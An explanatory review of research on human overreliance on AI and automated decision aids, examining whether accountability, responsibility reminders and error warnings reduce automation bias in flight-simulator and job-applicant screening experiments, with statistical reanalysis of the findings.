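# Do reminders of responsibility and warnings about AI errors reduce overreliance on AI advice?

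## What is overreliance on AI advice, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on AI advice means accepting the advice when it is wrong. For example, a student who copies a false date from a chatbot overrelies on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, in which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is hard because the person has to tell the two apart without already knowing the answer.

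Overreliance matters because lawmakers and employers count on a human to catch the AI's errors. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human supervision in high-impact areas (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). If the supervisor approves whatever the system recommends, the supervision catches no errors. Two remedies that would be easy to try are reminding people that the decision is theirs and warning them that the system makes mistakes.

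### Automation bias and its two errors

Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling or an attitude. Automation bias can lead to it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, they follow the recommendation instead of looking at the evidence. Automation bias and overreliance usually occur together, but not always. Someone who accepts correct advice without looking at the evidence shows automation bias but has not overrelied in that instance. It is also possible to overrely without automation bias, by studying the evidence carefully and still accepting wrong advice.

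Researchers sort the mistakes that result from overreliance into two types. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on decision aids of the kind found in cockpits, defines both. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or even when that information contradicts it. For example, a driver follows a navigation app into a one-way street, past a visible no-entry sign. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid did not detect it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it.

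Both errors also occur in more serious work. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that alerts prescribers to unsafe prescriptions. Correct support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who worked without it, and some participants also acted on false alerts. Switching the aid off is rarely an attractive solution, because correct support prevents so many errors.

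### Responsibility, accountability and two kinds of warning

A responsibility reminder tells users that the decision is theirs to make, without requiring them to do anything else. For example, a hospital might print "the final diagnosis is your responsibility" above the software's suggestion.

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's actions to others, a definition that *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions?* adopts from the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock. The hospital would create it by announcing that the head of department will review the week's diagnoses on Friday and ask for the reasons behind them. Li and Su (2026), in *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers*, add that the audience must be able to evaluate what it hears. They also suggest that expecting questions could lead people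 to criticise their own reasoning in advance and pay more attention to alternatives.

Making people accountable takes more than reminding them of their responsibility. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, a study of moral judgements, the researchers told one group that its members would have to justify the reasons behind their judgements, and then collected written justifications. They told the control group that its answers were anonymous and that the researchers would not see them. People who only see an on-screen reminder of whose decision it is don't have to justify anything, so a result for accountability doesn't automatically apply to reminders, or vice versa.

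Error warnings also come in two forms: a general warning that the AI can be wrong, and a stated error rate. For example, one group in Vicente and Matute's first experiment read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong". A stated rate gives people some idea of how cautious to be, but with either form they still have to work out which recommendations are wrong.

### The usual experiment

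That experiment is a good example of how researchers test such messages. Vicente and Matute asked 175 university students to imagine that they were clinicians looking for a rare (and fictitious) disease. Each student saw pictures of tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and had to classify each sample as positive or negative according to which colour predominated. A label above each picture gave the AI's recommendation. Of the 60 recommendations, 50 were right and 10 were wrong, and the wrong ones were all for samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The "AI" was a script, which made the experiment less realistic, but researchers who plant the errors know exactly how many there are, where they occur and what the right answers are.

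Students were randomly assigned to three groups before the task. One group read nothing about the accuracy of the recommendations, the second read that 20% were wrong, and the third read that 80% were correct. The task was otherwise the same, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from what they read about accuracy.

Experimenters differ over whether people should answer before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of reliance and found that in 20 of them people answered first, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. This design lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to show the advice from the start, as Vicente and Matute did. Schoeffer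 and colleagues note that many real decisions include no independent first answer, and that people who give one may cling to it. Researchers can also include a group that works without AI, as Vicente and Matute did in their third experiment, to show how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

Researchers use a manipulation check to find out whether participants took in the message, by asking them what they read or heard. In one of Skitka's experiments, 3 of the 40 students who worked with an automated aid reported that it was 100% reliable, although they had been told in the instructions that it was not.

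### From belief to behaviour

Researchers can measure four outcomes. They can ask people about feelings and beliefs, such as how much they trust the system. They can record verification, meaning how far people check the evidence behind a recommendation. They can also count how often people accept wrong advice and score the quality of the final decisions. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a study of software for screening job applicants, measured several of these separately. It tracked time, clicks and pages viewed as signs of verification, asked participants to rate their own decisions, and scored whether they had chosen the suitable applicants.

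A warning can change one of the four outcomes without changing the others. It may not lower trust, lower trust may not lead to more checking, checking may not expose the wrong advice, and exposing it may not improve decisions.

People can follow wrong advice even when they don't overestimate how accurate its source is. In Skitka's study, students did simulated flight tasks with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. On average, they estimated that about 82% of the aid's directives were right, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six directives that the instruments contradicted. Vicente and Matute found something similar in the group that read nothing about the AI's accuracy. These students estimated its error rate at 22.3%, which was closer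 to the true 16.7% than the estimates of either group that had received a figure. They still misclassified 29% of the samples that carried wrong advice, compared with 5% of the samples with the reverse mixture of colours, where the advice was right.

An accurate opinion of a system does not by itself protect people from its errors. Schoeffer and colleagues describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a person in a hurry may follow a system they do not much trust. People also cannot tell from the average quality of a system's recommendations whether a particular one is bad.

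More checking also doesn't necessarily lead people to accept fewer errors. People may open the right page but fail to understand it, and Kupfer and colleagues note that some users check the necessary information and still follow the incorrect advice. Li and Su observe that people who copy advice uncritically can still be right by chance, so a correct decision doesn't show that someone evaluated the advice carefully. For reasons like these, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging AI-assisted decisions by objective performance and recovery from errors, not only by people's confidence and trust.

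### One hundred cases

A numerical example illustrates the last link, from accepting wrong advice less often to making better decisions. Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications, and an AI recommends approving or refusing each one. The AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer overrides the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 (correct decision) | 8 (wrong decision) | 80 |
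| Advice is wrong | 12 (wrong decision) | 8 (correct decision) | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that the officer accepts, 12 out of 20, or 60%. Underreliance is the share of right advice that the officer rejects, 8 out of 80, or 10%. The officer decides 80 of the 100 cases correctly, 72 by following right advice and 8 by overriding wrong advice. This matches the AI's score on its own, because the officer corrects 8 of the AI's errors but adds 8 new ones.

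Two people can rely on AI advice very differently and still get the same score. Suppose one approves every recommendation unread, with overreliance of 100% and underreliance of zero. The other catches all 20 of the AI's errors but also rejects 20 good recommendations, with overreliance of zero and underreliance of 25%. Both get 80 of the 100 cases right. Schoeffer and colleagues make this point in general form and also show that people who follow AI advice equally often can differ in accuracy. In their example, an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows it in 7. The person gets 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the decisions right, depending on which seven recommendations they follow.

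A fall in overreliance therefore doesn't show on its own that decisions improved. A message that makes the officer warier of every recommendation will tend to reduce the 12 cases of overreliance and increase the 8 of underreliance, and accuracy rises only if the message removes more errors than it adds. Yet of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance (16 reported accuracy, which would at least show a net loss). The loan example is also simpler than many real decisions. A loan decision has two possible answers, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can replace it with another wrong diagnosis.

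### Other ways of counting

The share of wrong advice accepted has a known flaw: it includes cases in which the person would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues, whose proposal Raees and Papangelis describe, therefore look only at cases where a person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. They measure how often people who started out wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who started out right keep their answer despite wrong advice. In the formula Raees and Papangelis give, overreliance is the share of all initial disagreements in which people change a correct first answer to a wrong one. The loan officer's 60% could be much higher or lower under that formula, so overreliance rates from different papers are often not comparable. Comparing groups within one experiment is safer.

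Researchers also use measures that don't depend on whether the advice was right. Agreement is the share of decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first guess towards the AI's figure. Someone who first guesses 100, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A change in any of these measures shows that people are relying on the AI more or less, but not whether they are relying on it more appropriately.

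These measures require a definite piece of advice and a known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with chatbots often have neither. A conversation runs over many turns, a reply can be true in one sentence and false in the next, and a question about a career or a relationship may have no agreed answer. They suggest tracking how much of the output people adopt, whether people click on the sources, and whether they eventually reach their goal, perhaps weeks later. The few experiments they cite on reliance on language models mostly use a simpler task, in which people judge whether a factual statement is true or false.

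## What did the flight-simulator experiments find about accountability and warnings?

Some of the earliest experiments on these remedies came from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did research for NASA on the errors people make when cockpit software helps them decide. Most of their participants were students on simple simulated flights, but they also tested professional pilots. They tried making people accountable, teaching them about automation errors, adding a "Verify" prompt to the software and assigning a second crew member.

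### The flight task

The program, which NASA developed, divided a computer screen into four parts. In the first, students used a joystick to keep a moving circular target lined up with the symbol for their aircraft. This task ran continuously and needed the most attention. In the second, a small square crossed a map, and students had to press a button each time it passed a marker. The third showed gauges. When a gauge moved into its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button before the gauge returned to normal. The fourth displayed messages from an automated aid, which announced these events and recommended a response.

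In the baseline experiment, Skitka compared 80 students, some flying with the aid and some without it. Each student completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in total. At six of those events, the aid gave no message although the student needed to respond. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six. Students without it missed 0.18, so the events were easy enough to notice. Students with the aid seem to have stopped looking for events because the aid usually alerted them.

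At six other events, the aid gave a wrong directive. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they gave 83.03 correct responses, compared with 71.85 for students without the aid. A remedy that simply made students ignore the aid would have lowered their total number of correct responses.

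Answers to a questionnaire after the flights suggested that both responsibility and warnings might help. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to follow more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to miss more unannounced events (0.44). Students who thought the aid gave wrong directives more often tended to follow fewer of them (−0.44) and to miss fewer events (−0.35). One sentence in Skitka's text states this last result backwards, but the correlations are clear.

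Students filled in the questionnaire after flying, so their answers don't establish that feeling more responsible or trusting the aid less would prevent errors. Someone who had relied on the aid for an hour might well say afterwards that it had taken over the job, whatever they had thought at the start. To test whether a sense of responsibility prevents errors, researchers have to create it in some people and not in others.

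### Making students accountable

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested the effect of accountability on students using a flight simulator. Some students were accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, some for other aspects of the task, and some were not accountable at all. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced both omission and commission errors. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not.

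This makes sense if people focus on what they expect to be questioned about. A student who expects to answer for how well they tracked the target has good reason to watch the target but little reason to watch the gauges. Similarly, a claims handler who has to explain every delay but not every mistake may check the software's advice less often than before.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that the students in the earlier experiments also did the task in the presence of a researcher posing as an authority figure. People behave differently when an authority is watching, and most people who use an AI at work or at home have no authority figure beside them.

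Wilkins therefore tested 40 people in a computer game without an authority figure. Half of them expected an interview about their decisions afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The result suggests that expecting an interview can affect behaviour even without an authority figure present. It is weak evidence about overreliance, because Wilkins did not measure how often people accepted wrong advice, and people who think nobody is recording a game may not try very hard.

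Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017) is a more direct follow-up. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with help from an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. That fits the flight results, although 52 students is a small sample for an experiment that varies both reliability and accountability.

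### The pilots

The results for professional pilots are harder to interpret. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two parallel experiments on accountability, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also describes a benefit of perceived accountability in two groups of participants. The two publications share most of their authors and appeared in the same year, so they probably draw on the same experiments and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

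The researchers imposed accountability on some of the pilots, but this made no significant difference to performance. The benefit appeared only when the researchers later compared pilots who said they felt accountable with pilots who did not, so it does not show that airlines should remind pilots of their accountability.

That comparison is a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and double-check their instruments, even if the feeling doesn't cause the checking. Pilots who had checked carefully may also have been more willing to say afterwards that they felt accountable. And the researchers didn't plan the comparison in advance, which raises the risk that the pattern they found was due to chance.

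Even if feeling accountable makes pilots check more, a reminder would help only if it made pilots who lacked that feeling feel accountable. Imposing accountability was a stronger measure than a reminder, yet it did not measurably improve performance. Either it failed to make more pilots feel accountable, or the feeling was not what prevented the errors.

The professional pilots may have responded differently from the students because they already answer to their airline and to regulators, so an experimenter's demand for accountability adds little, while students in a laboratory have less at stake. The experiment with pilots may also have missed a small effect of imposed accountability.

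When the pilots explained their decisions, they also often recalled cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on people explaining themselves afterwards, because a pilot could sincerely cite an instrument reading that never occurred, and a reviewer who heard only the explanation would conclude that the pilot had checked.

### Training, a "Verify" prompt and a second crew member

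Skitka also tested remedies that involved no accountability, in an experiment with 144 students. They formed 48 crews of two and 48 "crews" of one, and each crew flew four flights. As before, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives. All the students learned at the start that the aid was quite reliable but could fail to announce events or recommend the wrong action, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. In other words, every group received a general error warning. The groups differed in what else they learned:

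| Training | What students learned in addition to the warning | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| Must verify | They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| Automation errors | They must check every directive, people tend to over-rely on such aids, and this leads to omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Students who were taught about automation errors followed about a third fewer wrong directives than students given normal training, but they still followed nearly two thirds of the wrong directives. They also followed significantly fewer than students who were instructed to verify the directives. The reduction relative to normal training was statistically significant for the teaching, but not for the instruction to verify by itself.

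The fuller training may have worked better because it taught students that people in their position tend to follow a directive even when the gauges contradict it, and explained how to prevent both errors. Students who hear only that "the aid can be wrong" may assume that they will notice when it is. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because the training combined several messages and Skitka did not test them separately.

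Even the students with the most effective training followed 43% of the wrong directives. They flew soon after the training, so it is unclear whether they would have done as well a month later. They had only heard about the errors, whereas some later training lets people experience an aid's failures. Skitka also does not report whether these students ignored more of the correct directives, as one would expect if the training had simply made them warier of the aid.

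Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid. The prompt had no effect on either kind of error. One likely reason is that it appeared with right and wrong directives alike, so students couldn't use it to tell which ones to check. A person who checks after the first few prompts and finds nothing wrong has little reason to keep checking. Skitka counted errors but not how often students looked at the gauges, so it is unclear whether the prompt led to more checking.

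A second crew member made no difference either. The pilot worked the controls, while the co-pilot was supposed to help watch for events and also solve 75 multiplication problems. People often put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The multiplication problems probably also distracted the co-pilot. A company that has two employees approve each AI recommendation may have the same problem if each assumes the other has checked it.

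None of these measures reduced omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whatever their training, prompt or crew size. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded in 2000 that omission errors come from lapses in vigilance, which may explain the result. A wrong directive from the aid at least gives the student a cue to check the gauges. When the aid misses an event, it displays no message, and therefore no "Verify" prompt. The student can then catch the event only by watching the gauges and map throughout the flight, which is much harder than remembering to check a message when it appears.

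### When does accountability improve judgment?

Accountability helped the students but did not measurably help the pilots. Mixed results like these are common in research on accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large literature on social judgments and choices to find out when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock later said in an interview for Beck's *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

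According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically under the following conditions:

- People learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion.
- They do not know what their audience thinks.
- The audience cares about how they reach the decision more than about the particular result.
- The audience is well informed, wants accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

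The timing matters because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. Tetlock told Beck that people who have to answer for something they can't undo spend most of their effort finding reasons why they were right. For example, a doctor who learns on Friday that a colleague will review Monday's diagnoses can no longer check the evidence behind them but can still prepare a defence.

The audience's views matter because agreeing with them takes less effort than thinking a question through. In *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested a model in which people who know their audience's view, and have not yet committed themselves to a position, simply move towards it. In the model, people who don't know the audience's view consider the question from several sides and try to anticipate objections. Accountability could therefore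 be harmful in an office where everybody knows that the manager is enthusiastic about the new AI, because an employee who has to justify each decision to that manager will find it easier to explain following the AI than overruling it.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviewed the laboratory experiments that provide most of the evidence for focusing on the process. People who expected to explain how they decided searched for information more thoroughly and judged probabilities more accurately than people who expected to answer for their results. One proposed reason is that people accountable for results are expected to be right but get no guidance on how. This kind of accountability may also make them so anxious that they think less flexibly.

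Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings apply directly to workplaces. In most of the experiments, people who were accountable for their process expected an interview about their reasoning, while some of those accountable for results only received a bonus for good ones. The interview may have made people feel that the researchers valued their contribution, which could explain some of the benefit. The experimenters also usually didn't tell people which procedure the evaluators would approve of. Organisations often have an official procedure, and employees can satisfy a reviewer by following it even when it is a poor one. For example, an employee who must tick "I reviewed the AI's recommendation" can do so without reviewing it carefully.

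### How the flight studies fit these conditions

The 2000 experiment does not fit the process condition well, because overall performance and decision accuracy are results, yet accountability for either reduced errors. This is less puzzling given how simple the flight task was. The students knew how to achieve these results, since they only had to look at the gauges and the map, which were always right. The usual objection to accountability for results, that people don't know how to achieve them, therefore did not apply.

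The audience's views were also less of a problem than in a discussion of politics. An experimenter who runs a flight simulation evidently wants correct responses, so a student who only wanted to please the experimenter would have done the same thing as one who only wanted to be accurate.

According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, accountability also reduces bias only when people were failing to use all the relevant information or to pay attention to how they were deciding. Omission errors in the flight task seem to be this kind of failure. Commission errors can happen in two ways, because a person can follow a wrong directive without looking at the gauges, or can look and still believe the aid. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls these "weak" and "strong" automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found signs of both, tracing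 commission errors partly to students not considering the other information and partly to a belief that the aid's judgment was better. Accountability gives people a reason to check the gauges, but someone who has checked them and still trusts the aid more needs a different remedy.

The failures in the 144-student experiment do not contradict Lerner and Tetlock, because the students did not expect to have to justify what they did. They were told "You must verify," but faced no questions if they ignored the instruction. A responsibility reminder doesn't make people expect questions either, so research on accountability gives little reason to expect one to work. Kupfer and colleagues later tested such a reminder on people screening job applicants.

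Accountability may not work even when the conditions are met. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, the study of moral judgments, found no significant effect of accountability for either the process or the outcome. This may be partly because people making moral judgments can't check a gauge for the right answer.

The always-accurate gauges are probably the biggest difference between these experiments and most uses of AI. A student who checked the gauges knew what to do, but a radiologist who takes a second look at an ambiguous scan may still not know whether the AI is right. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss a similar problem for intelligence analysts, who must decide from ambiguous evidence whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. Some countries that are doing so look innocent and some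 innocent ones look suspicious, so analysts will make errors however strong the pressure on them. Accountability can still affect which errors they make, because an analyst who fears blame for a missed threat will raise more false alarms. Similarly, pressure on radiologists to avoid the AI's errors could lead them to reject good advice along with the bad.

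## What happened when people screening job applicants were warned or told they were responsible?

To check screening software, a recruiter must read the applicants' files, which takes longer and leaves more to interpretation than reading gauges. Kupfer and colleagues used this kind of task to compare people who were warned about errors, people who were reminded of their responsibility, and a control group that received neither message.

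They expected both messages to help, partly because holding people accountable and teaching them about automation errors had reduced mistakes in the flight studies. They also drew on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory that says people process information either quickly, using rules of thumb, or slowly and critically. According to this theory, people are more likely to examine a recommendation critically if they feel responsible for the decision or doubt the recommendation's source.

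### The screening task

Participants imagined working in human resources. They used a dashboard to fill two posts, first head of a marketing department and then branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, they had a printed job description and up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants and rank them. The researchers had designed five of the ten to be more suitable than the rest, so each selection earned a score from 0 to 5. Choosing at random would score 2.5 on average.

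The dashboard's first page listed all ten applicants with a suitability rating and a few keywords from their CVs. Some participants saw the rating as a single percentage, others as separate five-point scores for education, abilities and personality. Clicking on an applicant opened an overview of that person's background. From there, participants could open charts comparing the applicant with the job requirements, or a transcript of the applicant answering a chatbot's questions about personality.

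Three ratings in each task were wrong. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential requirement, and one had a low rating because the dashboard did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could not see these errors on the first page, so anyone who chose from that page alone was trusting the ratings.

The final sample was 93 people with an average age of 23. About 90% were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and ten had some experience of human resources. The researchers excluded four people who were unusually fast in both tasks. Studies commonly do this to remove careless participants, but in a study of overreliance, the fastest people may be those who accepted the ratings without reading them.

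### What each group read

The 28 people in the control group read only a description of the dashboard, its levels and how to move between them.

The 33 people in the warning group also read that the system had produced its ratings by extracting information from the applications and comparing it with the job requirements. They read that errors might occur, according to earlier studies of similar systems, so it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding.

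The 32 people in the responsibility group read the basic description and then read that the dashboard supports the decision but does not make it. They also read about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. This article gives applicants the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. Participants read that they therefore had to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The researchers never asked these questions, and they explained this to participants at the end.

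The reminder combined a legal rule, a duty to verify and a statement of responsibility, and the announced questions added accountability. Even if the reminder had worked, the experiment could not have shown which part made the difference. The warning came with an explanation of the ratings and an instruction to check them, so any effect could not have been attributed to the warning alone.

### Did the messages get through?

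Both messages passed their manipulation checks. After the tasks, participants rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they knew errors might occur. The warning group averaged 4.03 and the other two groups 3.00. The second was that they had checked it because they felt responsible for the decision due to the GDPR. The responsibility group averaged 3.50, the warning group 2.70 and the control group 2.64.

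The question about responsibility is a weak test of whether participants felt responsible, though. A control participant who felt entirely responsible for the choice but had read nothing about the GDPR had little reason to agree. The responsibility group's higher score shows that its members remembered the legal text, but it is much weaker evidence that they felt more responsible than the other groups. Kupfer and colleagues point out that people in experiments generally expect the researchers to evaluate them, which may have made all three groups feel responsible.

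### More pages opened, similar choices

The table shows the main results. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

| Average per participant | Control | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, task 1 | 8.32 | 15.18* | 10.47 |
| Detail pages opened, task 2 | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Chatbot transcripts opened, task 2 | 1.21 | 2.33* | 1.75 |
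| Suitable applicants chosen, task 1 (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, task 2 (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

Warned participants opened nearly twice as many detail pages as the control group in the first task. In the second task they opened significantly more chatbot transcripts, clicked more within them and spent longer on them. The responsibility reminder did not significantly increase any measure of checking.

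Warned participants opened more pages but did not spend more time on the evidence. In the first task, they spent 121 seconds on the applicants' overview pages, compared with 234 seconds in the control group. Including detail pages and transcripts, the totals were 231 seconds for the warning group and 310 for the control group. In the second task, the totals were almost the same, at 337 and 344 seconds. Warned participants seem to have moved on sooner to the detail pages, where they spent about five seconds per page. That may be enough to read a chart, but it isn't clear that they examined the applicants more thoroughly.

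Some of the extra checking went to pages that were not very useful. People who opened more detail pages tended to choose better applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. For chatbot transcripts, the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.22. Yet transcripts were the only pages on which the warning made a significant difference in the second task. The warning contained no hint about what kind of error to expect. Someone who knew that the dashboard sometimes misreads qualifications would have checked the applicant's education first.

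Neither the warning nor the message about responsibility significantly improved participants' choices. Warned participants still rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs, which looks like misplaced confidence. This is less clear because only two of the four items on the rating scale were about whether participants had chosen the most suitable applicants. The other two were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked. Warned participants may have given higher ratings partly because they knew they had opened more pages.

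Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the reminder may have failed because it made people accountable for the result rather than the process. This explanation does not fit their own wording very well, because they told participants to expect questions about their reasoning.

### Could the experiment have detected an improvement?

The tasks left little room for improvement. The control group chose 4.10 and 4.46 suitable applicants out of five on average, so a message that prevented every mistake would have added only 0.90 and 0.54. Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were rather simple.

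The groups were also small, with 30 people in each. At that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference is at least about 0.72 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual scores are spread. The researchers had aimed to detect effects of 0.4 standard deviations with 90 participants in total, but that requires about 100 people in each of the two groups being compared.

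How large an improvement was it reasonable to expect? Suppose that the warning improves choices only by leading people to open more detail pages. In the first task, it raised the number of detail pages by 0.67 standard deviations. Suppose also that the correlation of 0.49 between opening these pages and choosing well is entirely causal, so that someone who opens one standard deviation more pages chooses 0.49 standard deviations better as a result. The expected improvement is then:

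0.67 × 0.49 ≈ 0.33 standard deviations

This amounts to about a quarter of an applicant per selection. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.33² ≈ 144

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the warning worked as supposed, an experiment with 30 people per group would have only about a 25% chance of finding a significant improvement in decisions.

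Assuming that the correlation is entirely causal probably overstates the expected improvement, because participants who were more interested in the task, or better at it, may have both opened more pages and chosen better applicants. If only half of the correlation is causal, the expected improvement falls to about 0.16 standard deviations, and researchers would need nearly 600 people per group to detect it.

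The observed difference in the first task was close to the prediction. On average, warned participants chose 0.29 more suitable applicants than the control group, or about 0.36 standard deviations. In the second task, they chose 0.07 fewer. The published averages and standard deviations give 95% confidence intervals for these differences of roughly −0.1 to 0.7 applicants in the first task and −0.5 to 0.3 in the second. The results therefore do not show whether the warning improved decisions modestly or not at all.

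The evidence that the warning increased checking is not very strong either. The researchers compared each message with the control group on nine measures of checking in each of two tasks, or 18 comparisons per message. Even if a message had no effect, about one of the 18 would be expected to reach significance by chance. Four did for the warning, but all four only narrowly passed the 5% threshold, and three of them were the time, clicks and pages for the same transcripts. However, the warning group had a higher average than the control group on 16 of the 18 measures, with time on the overview pages the only exception in each task. The warning seems more likely than not to increase how many pages people open, but the true effect may well be smaller than 0.67.

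These results also do not establish that warnings work better than reminders. The responsibility group opened 2.15 more detail pages than the control group in the first task, but the confidence interval (−3.90 to 8.20) includes the warning's effect of 6.86. The difference of 4.7 pages between the two messages is not statistically significant (p is about 0.08, calculated from the published figures). Still, the results resemble those of Skitka's crews, for whom teaching about automation errors worked better than an instruction to verify. Perhaps people need a reason to expect mistakes before an instruction to check has much effect.

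### A second analysis of the same experiment

*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) also describes an experiment that tested these two messages on people screening applicants. The 93 participants match the earlier sample in age, gender and field of study, the tasks are the same, and five of the paper's six authors also worked on the earlier article. The paper almost certainly reanalyzes the same data, so it should not count as a replication.

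The new analysis traces the order in which participants opened pages. In 31 of the 186 selections, they never went beyond the first page. Thirteen people did this in both tasks and another five in the first task only. All 31 selections contained at least one error. Participants overall tended to focus on the applicants at the top of the dashboard's ranking. In the first task, for example, 36 people looked at the top-ranked applicant more often than at any other. Participants who spread their attention more evenly made better selections.

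Malin and colleagues report that neither message had a "moderating effect", meaning that neither changed the link between spreading attention evenly and choosing well. A warning could still lead people to open more pages, and to choose better as a result, without changing that link.

The researchers' regression adjusted for gender, the type of display and how evenly people spread their attention. The warning group's share of suitable choices was 5.4 percentage points higher than the control group's (standard error 2.6 points), or about a quarter of an applicant over five choices. The responsibility group's share was 1.2 points lower than the control group's, which is well within the range of chance. When the researchers also adjusted for how many overview and detail pages people viewed, the warning group's advantage shrank to 3.9 points and was no longer significant, as one would expect if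 the warning worked partly by making people check more.

This is weak evidence that the warning improved decisions, because the regression leaves out the 31 selections in which people opened no further pages. A warning may affect whether people open those pages, so the people who remain in each group are no longer a random sample. The regression also appears to treat two selections by the same person as independent, which would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

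Both articles overstate the benefit of the warning. Kupfer and colleagues recommend informing people about errors to "enhance decision quality", and Malin and colleagues cite the earlier article as evidence that this improves decisions. In that earlier study, the warning improved only participants' ratings of their own decisions.

### Later hiring experiments

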